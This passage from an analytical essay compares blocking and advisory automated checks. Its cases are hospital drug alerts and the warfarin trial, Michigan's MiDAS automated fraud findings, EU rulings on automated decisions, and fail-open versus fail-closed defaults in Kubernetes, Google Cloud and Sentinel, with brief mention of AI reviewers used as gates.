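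Wu extends the rule to software that takes actions, so that a model may propose an action but not determine which one the software carries out. This extension is untested. It would rule out merging a change as soon as an AI reviewer reports no problems, but would allow Google's compiler checks, which are deterministic.

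## Hospital alerts that stop an order and alerts that can be dismissed

Software companies such as Google relied largely on experience to decide which findings may stop a programmer's work. Hospital researchers have tested a similar choice by randomly assigning clinicians to different kinds of alert.

In many hospitals, clinicians order drugs through software that checks each order before it reaches the pharmacy. The software applies fixed rules to the order and the patient's record to detect problems such as an excessive dose, an allergy, or a dangerous combination with another drug. If the order breaks a rule, an alert appears. Passive alerts and soft stops are advisory. A passive alert shows information and needs no response, while a soft stop interrupts the clinician, who can carry on after acknowledging it or typing a reason. A hard stop blocks the order, either completely or until someone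 else, such as a pharmacist, lifts the block.

Unlike most findings about code, a drug alert can be accurate and still be the wrong advice, because a patient may need two drugs that interact.

### Blocking a dangerous pair of drugs

Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*, describe a trial that their team ran at two Philadelphia hospitals and published in the *Archives of Internal Medicine* in 2010. It concerned prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that makes bleeding much more likely. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered the two together, but some clinicians still prescribed both.

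The team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians, to a blocking alert or to the usual phone call. The alert blocked an order for warfarin or the antibiotic if the patient was already on the other drug, and it blocked simultaneous orders for both. Its message told clinicians to stop the antibiotic before ordering warfarin, or to call the pharmacy if the patient urgently needed the antibiotic.

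Penn Medicine, the university health system that runs the hospitals, called this a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could get around it by phoning the pharmacist or by entering preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection, as the reason for the antibiotic. Entering the reason involved nobody else, so for that use the alert was effectively a soft stop. Clinicians overrode seven alerts by entering that reason.

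The last two rows of this table come from HealthExec's *AIM Feature*.

| | Blocking alert | Phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians analysed | 985 | 986 |
| Alerts, or orders that would have caused one | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Drug reordered within ten minutes | 83 | 128 |
| Reorders of warfarin alone | 78 | 121 |

The blocking alert reduced the probability of reordering by about half, from 86.5% to 42.8%. After adjustment, the odds of reordering were 88% lower (95% interval 67% to 95.5%). Strom and Schinnar describe this as clinicians being 88% less likely to reorder, which treats odds as probability. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, though the groups still differed at the end.

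The trial compares a block with a pharmacist's phone call, because nobody in the control group saw a pop-up that they could dismiss. The ten-minute limit may also have made the calls look less effective than they were, because cancellations did not count if the pharmacist called after the limit.

### Four patients who went without a drug

Each month, the team also looked for patients who had gone without a drug they needed. By February 2007, it had found four in the blocking group. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive preventive doses of it. The other two had their warfarin delayed, one by a day and the other by three. Their records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial after six months. The board had at first been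 so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical.

The likely explanation, according to Brian Strom, who led the trial, is that clinicians who met the block got distracted and never called the pharmacy (International Business Times, *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*). The rule was medically sound and clinicians could override it, but the override depended on a busy person remembering to call. The trial's main measure could not reveal this problem, because it counted forgetting a needed drug as a success, the same as dropping a dangerous order.

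About 8% of the 52 patients with alerts in the blocking group had a delay or omission (95% interval roughly 2% to 19%). Clinicians in that group also dropped about 85 more orders than they would have at the control group's rate, or 21 for each patient who had a delay or omission. Even if every dropped order was an improvement, the block did more good than harm only if a delay was less than 21 times as harmful as prescribing the pair. The true ratio may be less favourable to the block, since several of the 85 orders could have been for the same patient.

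Nobody knows how much bleeding the block prevented. Strom and Schinnar write that researchers would have to review the records of patients who received both drugs before they could weigh the benefits against the harms. David Bates, a physician who wrote an editorial about the trial, judged that the patients who needed the antibiotic were at greater risk without it than from the interaction. About 300 patients a year at these hospitals received both drugs, some for good reason, including certain HIV patients. Strom would reserve hard stops for cases with no such exceptions, such as prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

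### Requiring an answer without blocking

Blocking an order also interrupts the clinician, and the interruption alone might have changed what clinicians prescribed. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested this with 1,963 clinicians and a different pair of drugs, warfarin and anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen. One group saw a commercial passive alert, and the other saw an alert that required a response. Clinicians dropped the order after 28% of the passive alerts (154 of 560) and 25% of the alerts that required a response (114 of 464). The adjusted difference could easily be due to chance.

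The two trials involved different drugs, so the 25% is not directly comparable with the 57.2% for the blocking alert. But together they suggest that an alert's ability to stop the order mattered more than whether it demanded attention.

Much larger and more recent records show a similar pattern, though without random assignment. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 123,914 prescriptions that software flagged in 2024 at a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital.

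| Level | What the physician had to do | Flagged | Not issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.91% |

The levels cover different problems, so the table exaggerates the effect of the level. The hospital put wrong doses, which are easy to correct, mostly at the warning level, and had downgraded doubtful reasons for prescribing a drug to reminders. One rule about a children's nasal spray accounts for 37% of the prescriptions that were not issued. The study had no independent check on whether the flags were right and did not track patient outcomes.

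Physicians could easily get past the warning level. Across all levels, 97% of the prescriptions for which a physician typed a reason were issued. When a pharmacist was online, the software sent them the prescription and the reason, but it released the prescription if they didn't answer within 30 seconds, which makes the referral fail-open. Pharmacists missed this deadline in 295 of 1,384 reviews, and 221 of those prescriptions were issued. Physicians could also overrule a pharmacist's refusal by typing another reason.

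The nasal spray shows how a deterministic check can miss the same error thousands of times. The ordering software filled in a default of two sprays, meaning two in each nostril, the adult dose. The checking software treated that number as the total for both nostrils, which is the correct dose for children aged 3 to 11, so it raised no alert. The rule flagged two to four prescriptions a month before pharmacists corrected it in April 2024, and 3,022 in May.

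### Hard stops in other hospitals

TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports on a 2018 Yale University review of 32 studies. Only four compared hard stops directly with soft stops. Three favoured hard stops, and the fourth, on reminders to renew orders for restraining patients, found no difference.

Eleven of the 15 studies that measured clinicians' actions found that hard stops improved the delivery of care, but only half of the studies that measured patients' health found a benefit. No study compared how often patients were harmed under hard stops and under alerts that can be dismissed. So the evidence that hard stops change what clinicians do is much stronger than the evidence that they make patients safer.

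Eleven of the 32 studies reported unintended consequences, including delayed care and more frequent alerts. Some clinicians also found ways around the block. At one hospital, a note template required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy, but they avoided the template and recorded the purpose no more often than before. In another study, the researchers suspected that clinicians entered false values to stay below the threshold for a hard stop. Many clinicians clicked through a compulsory pain assessment by the fastest route, even when this left contradictory records. Such workarounds damage the data that later checks depend on, and a drop in recorded blocks may be due to evasion.

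*Head-to-Head Comparison of "Soft Stop" and "Hard Stop" alerts* (Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues, 2026), a more recent comparison with a different weakness, studied tests for *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes diarrhoea, at a 652-bed hospital. Laxatives also cause diarrhoea, and 35 of 89 patients with positive tests had recently taken them. A soft stop advised against testing such patients, and for six months a physician contacted everyone who ignored it. The hospital's infection rate did not change during the soft stop, but it fell after a hard stop prevented these tests.

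But hospitals count these infections from positive tests, so blocking tests can lower the rate without making anyone healthier. Some of the missing cases were probably patients who carried the bacterium and had diarrhoea from laxatives. Others may have been real infections that nobody diagnosed, which a fair comparison would also have to count.

Repeat laboratory tests are better suited to blocking, since the clinician often already has a recent result. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes an earlier programme that blocked repeat orders for more than 1,200 tests unless the physician phoned the laboratory. Physicians phoned about only 3% of the alerts, and the hospital avoided $183,586 in costs over two years, not counting the physicians' time on the phone.

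### What an override rate can show

Hospitals can't block every order that breaks a rule, so most alerts can be dismissed, and clinicians often dismiss them. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) cites override rates between 46.2% and 96.2% for rule-based systems. People often attribute these rates to alert fatigue, in which clinicians see so many irrelevant alerts that they start ignoring relevant ones too.

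A high override rate can mean that clinicians are right to dismiss the alerts, so it doesn't prove fatigue. PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019) summarises a study of nearly 340,000 overridden alerts. Almost all overrides of alerts about duplicate drugs and allergies were appropriate, but most overrides of alerts about a patient's age or poor kidney function were inappropriate. Google's measure of effective false positives would count both groups of overrides against the software, even though clinicians were usually at fault in the second group.

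Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue and only three reported how often overrides were inappropriate. They argue that if clinicians were simply tired of alerts, they would override every type at a similar rate. If clinicians wrongly dismiss one type in particular, they may be underestimating the danger it warns about, and a clearer message could help more than fewer alerts. The paper recommends diagnosing fatigue from a large and lasting fall in appropriate responses relative to an earlier baseline. The declining effect of the warfarin alert might fit that description, but the trial did not assess whether each response was appropriate.

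Alerts still seem to improve prescribing on the whole. In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) found a benefit in 58 of 69 studies. Randomised trials showed a benefit less often (8 of 13) than other designs (50 of 56), which suggests that weaker designs inflate the total. Only 11 studies reported on patients' health, and seven of those found a benefit. Bell and colleagues count the warfarin trial as showing a benefit for prescribing but not for patients' health.

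### Filtering alerts with machine learning

Several newer systems use machine learning to raise fewer alerts. MedGuard, the system in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, flags prescriptions that don't match the patient's recorded diagnoses. It raised alerts on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and physicians accepted 56.55% of the alerts. The override rate was therefore about 43%, slightly below the lowest figure for rule-based systems. But physicians could accept an alert by adding a missing diagnosis, which corrects the record without changing the treatment. The study also had no control group.

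At Sheba Medical Center in Israel, a commercial system called MedAware raised about a hundredth as many alerts as the older rules. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports that the alerts were five times more clinically relevant and caused over eight times as many prescribing changes. If these are rates per alert, the hospital got about a twentieth as many relevant alerts and less than a tenth as many changes, so the higher precision came with a large loss of recall. The paper also reports that existing software at two Boston medical centres would have missed 68.2% of MedAware's alerts, so the system may be more useful as an addition to the old rules than as a replacement.

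Other filters learn which alerts each prescriber tends to dismiss. If clinicians wrongly dismiss most alerts about kidney function, such a filter could learn to hide them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that these filters have proved feasible only in single-site studies.

### When delay is cheap

Under the formula in the previous section, the decision to block a change depends heavily on how much harm a delay does. Suppose people fix 13.5% of real problems after advice, the share of orders that clinicians dropped in the warfarin trial's control group. If delaying a sound change does a tenth as much harm as letting a defective one through, blocking is worthwhile once the chance of a defect exceeds about 10%. If the delay does ten times as much harm as the defect, that chance must exceed 92%.

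Delaying a software change by a day rarely endangers anyone, so the harm that ended the warfarin trial is a weak argument against blocking a routine change. It is a stronger argument against blocking an urgent repair, such as one that closes a security hole attackers are already using or restores a failed service.

A programmer whose change is blocked may turn to other work and forget to override the block, as the clinicians apparently did, and a needed repair could remain undone without anyone noticing. A company can reduce this risk by naming a person to follow up each blocked change and setting a deadline for a decision. It should also count the changes that programmers abandoned after a block separately from those they corrected.

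## Automated fraud findings without human review in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, which pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs, used a computer system called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS looked for signs of fraud, decided cases and started collecting money from the people it accused. Some of them say they found out only when the state took their tax refunds, whereas a clinician who met a blocking alert knew about it at once and could phone the pharmacy.

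The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* (2020) describes how Michigan's automated fraud findings worked. A contractor had recommended automation partly to change an agency culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they considered the finding too punitive.

### From a wage mismatch to a debt

Under Michigan law, fraud requires an overpayment and an intentional false statement or omission that caused it. MiDAS first looked for overpayments by comparing the benefits a person had received with the wages that employers reported for each quarter. It flagged anyone who had received both in the same quarter.

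That overlap is often innocent, because people lose jobs in the middle of a quarter. The agency asked employers to list wages week by week, but if an employer gave only a total, MiDAS divided it equally among the quarter's 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight. MiDAS would credit her with $500 for each week, so she would appear to have worked the whole time she was claiming.

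One plaintiff, Khadija Cole, received a notice stating that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. The agency demanded that she repay $4,706 in benefits and pay a penalty of $18,824. The identical wages suggest that the agency had no weekly figures when it accused her. They don't prove that she was innocent, and she later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy.

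After flagging a case, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. The second question had eight possible answers. Three of them led to a finding of fraud even if the person had denied any intent. One was "I needed the money", and the other two said that someone else had filed or reported for them. The software could not determine whether anyone had meant to mislead the agency.

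People who had chosen electronic correspondence had 10 days to reply, and the rest had 14. If no reply arrived in time, MiDAS made a default finding that the person had knowingly deceived the agency. The penalty was four times the overpayment if that was $500 or more, and usually twice if it was less. Interest ran at 1% a month. Anyone who didn't appeal within 30 days received a demand for payment, after which the state could take their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

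### Silence as proof of intent

Some people never received the questionnaire. MiDAS could check claims going back six years, so it sent questionnaires to people who had stopped claiming long before and had little reason to check their accounts. Its emails contained instructions to log in but didn't mention fraud or eligibility. When the post office returned letters, the agency left the old address in the system and kept sending mail there. Michelle Davison gave the agency the address of a homeless shelter by phone in December 2014. The agency never resent the questionnaire, and it found her guilty of fraud 17 days after her call.

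Others received the questions but neglected them. Someone opened Patti Jo Cahoo's online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding, and she admitted that she regularly deleted the agency's emails. The agency billed her for $7,095 in benefits plus a $28,380 penalty. Another plaintiff, Hyon Pak, had answered three earlier questionnaires and apparently thought the next two were duplicates. A guilty person might also not answer, so silence alone doesn't show whether someone committed fraud.

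Under the definitions in the first section, these cases had no valid verdict on intent. MiDAS applied a fail-closed default by deciding cases without an answer against the claimant. It also recorded the missing answer as a proven violation, which added a penalty and a fraud record to whatever the person might have owed. To be cautious with public money, an agency could have held a payment or asked for the overpayment back without accusing anyone of lying.

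A company that blocks a sound software change loses the use of that change, so it has a reason to reconsider a bad default. When MiDAS wrongly found fraud, by contrast, the state collected money from the claimant. Under the rule used for language-model judges, a system without a human reviewer should block when the probability of fraud exceeds $a/(a+b)$, where $a$ is the loss from a false block and $b$ is the loss from a miss. If the agency counts only its own losses, $a$ is close to zero and almost any suspicion justifies a finding. If $a$ is a wrongful penalty of four times the overpayment and $b$ is the overpayment, the threshold is 80%.

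### How often the findings survived review

The agency later re-examined its findings in several batches, and the published totals cover different groups of cases. In this table, precision is the share of fraud findings that the reviewers upheld.

| Cases | How the agency first decided them | Number | Reversed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First review, 2016 | By computer | 22,427 | 20,965 (93.5%) | 6.5% |
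| Partial review, May 2017 | Flagged by computer, some staff involvement | 14,454 | 6,872 (47.5%) | 52.5% |
| Final review, August 2017 | By computer | 40,195 | 85% | 15% |
| Final review, August 2017 | Flagged by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 56% |

The first row comes from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), and the second from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The last two come from the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which covers only findings that nobody had appealed. The batches probably overlap, so adding the rows would count some cases twice.

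Appealed cases are another separate group, because people who appeal may have stronger cases or more help. The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan's jobless benefits program* cites figures from the state's Auditor General showing that appeals upheld only 8% of the computer's fraud findings, reversed or dismissed 64%, and sent 22% back to the agency.

The widely quoted 93% error rate therefore applies to the first batch, while the rate for computer decisions in the final review was 85%. University of Michigan STPP (2024), a public policy programme, estimates that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused. In early 2017 the agency had given that same number for everyone whose case was under review, including people whose fraud findings it later upheld.

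The number of cases decided without a person is also disputed. In the final review, the computer had resolved 64% of the unappealed cases. But the agency also estimated that only about 14.8% of all its fraud findings potentially came from what the plaintiffs in an earlier lawsuit called "auto-adjudication". An employee could carry out any stage of a case except generating the questionnaire, so the number depends on whether opening a file or recording that no reply had come counts as human involvement.

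Many reversals mean only that nobody had proved fraud, and some of the accused may have committed it. Reviewers overturned every finding that rested only on a missing reply, and they overturned findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures. The reviews also cover only people the agency had accused, so they can't show how much fraud MiDAS missed.

According to the agency, most of the people whose findings it reversed in the final review had received money they weren't entitled to, but hadn't intended fraud. If so, the flags were much better at detecting overpayments than fraud. The percentages imply about 44,100 reversals and 18,700 upheld findings. More than half of the reversed cases and all of the upheld ones would have involved an overpayment, which is at least 65% of the 62,784 cases, but only about 30% were upheld as fraud. On that evidence, it would have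 been reasonable to send a letter asking about a possible overpayment, but not to impose a fourfold penalty.

### Why staff involvement helped so little

The cases that went to an investigator had a precision of 56%, below the 80% threshold. That was higher than the precision of the computer's own decisions, but the agency didn't assign cases to the two routes at random, so the investigators may have received clearer cases.

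In the partial review, averaged wages accounted for 72% of the reversals, or about 4,950 cases. An employee who accepted the averages as evidence would repeat the computer's mistake, even after reading the file carefully. In another 15%, the agency obtained new information by contacting the claimant, which it could have done before accusing anyone. In 5%, the agency's own records showed no overpayment.

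Staff who decided cases used the same decision trees as MiDAS. When the questionnaire was on paper, an employee might only click to confirm that no reply had arrived. In Pak's case, an employee typed in his old answers and opened the investigation, and about four hours later an automatic process changed its status from awaiting a decision to closed. One agency employee testified that she saw no sign of automatic adjudication in his file, and another swore that she had decided the case herself.

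The data may also have been faulty. *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a *Detroit Free Press* report carried by Government Technology, describes state records that point to a failure in importing data. As a result, the system often made accusations without all the information it needed. A reviewer with the same incomplete record would have had no better basis for a decision.

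Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the decision trees for fraud and that the agency ignored him. His account appears in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The agency's director switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. A month later, the US Department of Labor warned her that an automated system may not make fraud determinations. Automating the decisions had only postponed the human work, and agency staff had to review more than 60,000 cases.

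### Lawsuits and payments

The first lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, ended in February 2017 with an agreement to review the automated findings. That August, the agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million to people whose findings it had reversed.

In a second case, Grant Bauserman sued for damages as well as refunds. He had received a demand for $19,910 and protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. Three months later, it decided that he had been entitled to his benefits and declared its findings void. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held, four to three, that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their constitutional rights and no other adequate remedy exists.

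The state then settled for $20 million. The Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval in January 2024. *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, a notice from the plaintiffs' lawyers at Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers, reports that more than 3,000 people share the money, an average of less than $6,700 each. Many others had lost the chance to claim because a court had ruled earlier that the six-month deadline began when the state first took a person's money.

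In the federal case brought by Cahoo and others, the trial judge found strong evidence that MiDAS had failed to meet basic requirements of due process, but refused to let the accused sue as one class because the system had harmed them in different ways. In 2023 an appeals court dismissed the claims against two of the agency's managers in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (FindLaw). It held that no established law had made it clear to the managers that the questionnaires and notices were unlawful, since the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a right of appeal before they lost any money. The court didn't decide whether the questionnaires and notices were lawful. Claims against two contractors were still pending.

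The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic era lawsuit* (2025) describes a later $55 million settlement with more than 23,000 people over benefits paid during the pandemic. The agency had collected from Bauserman despite a protest, but in this settlement it promised not to collect overpayments until claimants have used up their rights to protest and appeal.

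### When European law treats advice as a decision

MiDAS made decisions itself, whereas many other systems produce a score or a recommendation and leave the decision to someone else. European law has had to settle when someone else is really making the decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

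SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It described its method in general terms, kept the weights secret, and argued that it only supplied information while the banks made the decisions.

The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was low. The Court of Justice also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted, because SCHUFA could have said that it had decided nothing, and the bank would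 usually have been unable to explain the score.

Under the ruling, a score counts as a decision only if the recipient relies on it strongly enough, which a national court has to determine, and one of the exceptions may still apply. An employee who only passes the score on doesn't make the decision any less automated. European data protection authorities have advised that human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The GDPR doesn't cover Michigan's agency, but an investigator who applied MiDAS's decision trees to MiDAS's wage figures would have had trouble meeting that standard.

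A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held (C-203/22) that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the assessment had used her data, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. If the assessor claims a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh that claim against her right to an explanation.

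Legislators have since moved towards allowing more automated decisions. The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits them more widely than the GDPR does, with safeguards such as a right to human intervention. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which such decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

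### Testing an advisory label

These laws protect people, but the question in SCHUFA, how far the recipient relies on the result, applies equally to an auditor of code. Anthropic's code reviewer only comments on changes, but its important findings become blocking if a team's own software blocks every change that has one. Tencent's analyser is formally a gate, but people judge every alarm, so its findings work more like advice.

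MiDAS's fraud findings took effect unless the accused person protested within 30 days, whereas a review comment usually has no effect if the recipient ignores it. The right of appeal therefore didn't make the findings advisory, especially for people who didn't know there was anything to appeal.

Even if a person must act before a finding takes effect, the finding may still decide the outcome in practice. The rate at which people follow the auditor can't show whether this is happening, because they should usually follow an accurate auditor. Suppose two reviewers each receive 100 flags, of which 90 are correct, and each upholds 90, so both agree with the auditor 90% of the time. The first rejects the ten wrong flags. The second rejects ten at random, which on average means rejecting nine correct flags and upholding nine of the ten wrong ones.

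An organisation can tell the two apart by mixing flags it knows to be wrong into the reviewers' work and counting how many they reject. In the example, the first reviewer would reject all of them and the second about 10%. If reviewers reject few of these flags, the auditor is in effect making the decision, and its findings need the precision of a blocking check. The organisation should also find out why the reviewers missed the errors. Extra time would help a reviewer rushing through a queue, but it would have done little to help a Michigan investigator who had only a quarterly total and no weekly wages to compare it with.

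## What happens when a check cannot run

Michigan's fraud software treated a claimant's missing reply as proof of guilt. An automated auditor can also fail to reply, because it crashed, ran out of time or had the wrong settings. A default setting then determines whether the item being checked is stopped or goes through.

Engineers who prefer to block an action when its check cannot run can appeal to "fail-safe defaults", the principle that a system should refuse access unless it has a reason to grant it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975; relevant page reproduced in Levchenko, 2017, *Principles*) includes it among eight design principles and credits it to E. Glaser. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to keep out someone who should get in, and people quickly notice. A mistake in a mechanism that lists what to refuse tends to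 let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

The same reasoning applies to auditors that crash. A crash produces neither a pass nor a report of problems, so the change waits if it needs an explicit "pass" and goes in if the auditor only reports problems.

In *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, Massacci questions whether refusal is still the safe choice now that software controls cars and planes. Some patients in the warfarin trial had to wait for antibiotics, which is a reason to question whether refusal is safe in hospitals too.

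### A scanner with nothing to look for

*When a Commit Guard Cannot Run, It Must Block* (2026) is a programmer's account of an unnoticed failure in a scanner that searched each change for passwords and confidential names before the change entered the records. A helper program supplied the list of search patterns. When the helper couldn't find a software library it needed, it printed an error and returned nothing. The scanner treated this as an empty list, found no matches and approved the change.

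The programmer's computer had three versions of Python, and the usual one had the library. The scanner worked in sessions that used that version and failed only in sessions that used another. A working scan normally produced little output, so it looked much like a broken one. The programmer learned how long the protection had been weak only from a later audit.

The repaired scanner requires the helper to finish without an error, print a marker at the end of its output and supply at least one pattern. A faulty list of permitted exceptions could still erase every match the scanner had found, so a further repair made the scanner test that list before using it. The programmer now recommends breaking a required check on purpose, in a safe environment, to see whether this blocks the change.

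### Separate settings for violations and breakdowns

Kubernetes, which runs applications on groups of computers, lets operators choose what happens when a check cannot run. Its API server receives every request to start or change an application and can first send the request to an outside checker, called a webhook. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, the checker allows or refuses the request and can attach a warning to either answer. The server waits ten seconds for the answer unless the operator sets another limit between one and 30 seconds. If the checker returns an error or doesn't answer in time, a setting called `failurePolicy` determines what happens to the request. "Fail", the default, rejects it, and "Ignore" lets it continue.

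This setting has no effect on violations that the checker finds. An operator who wants only advice can have the checker allow every request and attach warnings, which gives four combinations:

| | Checker refuses violations | Checker only warns about violations |
|---|---|---|
| `failurePolicy: Fail` | Violations stop. Unchecked requests stop. | Violations go through with a warning. Unchecked requests stop. |
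| `failurePolicy: Ignore` | Violations stop. Unchecked requests go through. | Violations go through with a warning. Unchecked requests go through. |

Simpler rules can run inside the API server, without an outside checker. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* gives the example of a rule that limits an application to five copies. The operator chooses what happens when a request violates the rule: "Deny" rejects the request, "Warn" sends a warning to the person who made it, and "Audit" records the violation in a log. The server disregards errors in the rule under "Ignore" and treats them as violations under "Fail". A broken rule set to both "Fail" and "Warn" therefore produces only a warning. An operator can't set one of these built-in rules to warn about violations but block requests that it couldn't check.

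The two settings are easy to confuse. According to one sentence in the same guide, `failurePolicy` determines what happens to violations, which contradicts the more precise Kubernetes reference pages. Suppliers also disagree about the right default. KEDA's *Admission Webhooks*, the documentation for version 2.10 of an add-on that adjusts how many copies of an application run, lists "Ignore" as the default.

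Kubernetes counts rejected requests by cause. In its example, a checker refused 13 requests, and two more were rejected because checkers failed. An operator who saw only the total of 15 might look for 15 bad requests. The counter leaves out requests that went through unchecked under "Ignore", so a low count doesn't show that the checkers are working.

Some webhooks modify requests instead of approving or rejecting them, for instance by raising the number of copies to a required minimum. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends letting these fail open and having a separate checker inspect the result. If the modifying webhook breaks, requests that already comply still go through, and the checker can reject those that don't.

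### When the checker causes the outage

On June 12, 2025, a broken checker caused Google Cloud to reject requests around the world. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's report on the incident. A program called Service Control checks that each request is authorised and within the customer's quota. Two weeks before the incident, Google had added a quota check without proper error handling. Google released it one region at a time, but no policy then in use triggered the new code, so the gradual release did not reveal the flaw. Then a new policy with blank fields spread to every region within seconds and crashed Service Control in each one.

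Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes, knew the cause within ten, and had switched off the faulty check within 40. But in one large region, all the restarting checkers queried the same database at once and overloaded it, and full recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes. In its *Incident Review* (2025), GitLab, which hosts software projects, reported almost three hours of disruption to its services.

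Saltzer and Schroeder were right that people quickly notice a refusal. Google's engineers responded within minutes, while the password scanner failed unnoticed. But Google's customers still lost hours of service, and Google promised to redesign Service Control so that it fails open. Failing open is sensible for quotas, since a customer who exceeds one for an hour probably does little harm. It would be much riskier for authorisation, because strangers could get in, so a checker that does both jobs needs a separate default for each.

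A fail-closed checker can also fail without disrupting running services. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2020-09-07* (2020) describes a faulty Kubernetes checker that refused every new rule for routing traffic. The fault took over three hours to resolve, but the only recorded impact was that new services couldn't get a route.

Egan describes a much worse case at the consulting company Jetstack in *How a simple admission webhook lead to a cluster outage*. During an upgrade, a Kubernetes server tried to update one of its own settings, but the checker, which had no rule about that setting, didn't respond. The server couldn't finish starting, and the computers in the cluster couldn't reliably report that they were healthy, so an automatic repair service kept destroying and recreating them. This cut off every team using the cluster. Jetstack deleted the checker's configuration to restore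 service, and later limited the checker to the two types of request its rules covered.

Some checkers block their own repair. A Kubernetes checker that must approve new programs, for example, may have to approve its own replacement. In *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (2026), the programmer Christopher Meiklejohn describes a gate he built that required AI agents to file a permit and proof of testing with each change. One version updated the proof file at every submission and then rejected the submission because a file had changed, so nobody could submit anything, including a fix.

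After Meiklejohn repaired the gate, it approved a change that left every page of his app blank, because the tests checked only the loading screen. Undoing the change normally would have meant waiting about ten minutes for the same gate, so he restored an older version directly through his hosting service. Kubernetes operators can prepare for such emergencies by exempting people with a "breakglass" permission from a check.

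### An override that works only for real violations

HashiCorp makes Terraform, software that sets up servers and networks from configuration files, and Sentinel, which checks those files against a company's rules. HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels* describes how strictly Sentinel can apply a rule:

| Level | What happens after a violation |
|---|---|
| Advisory (the default) | The work continues with a warning or a log entry |
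| Soft mandatory | The work stops unless someone overrides the rule |
| Hard mandatory | The work stops until the configuration complies or someone removes the rule |

The operator sets a rule's enforcement level separately from its logic. A company could therefore use the same rule against installing software outside business hours as advice for its test systems and as a hard block for its live ones.

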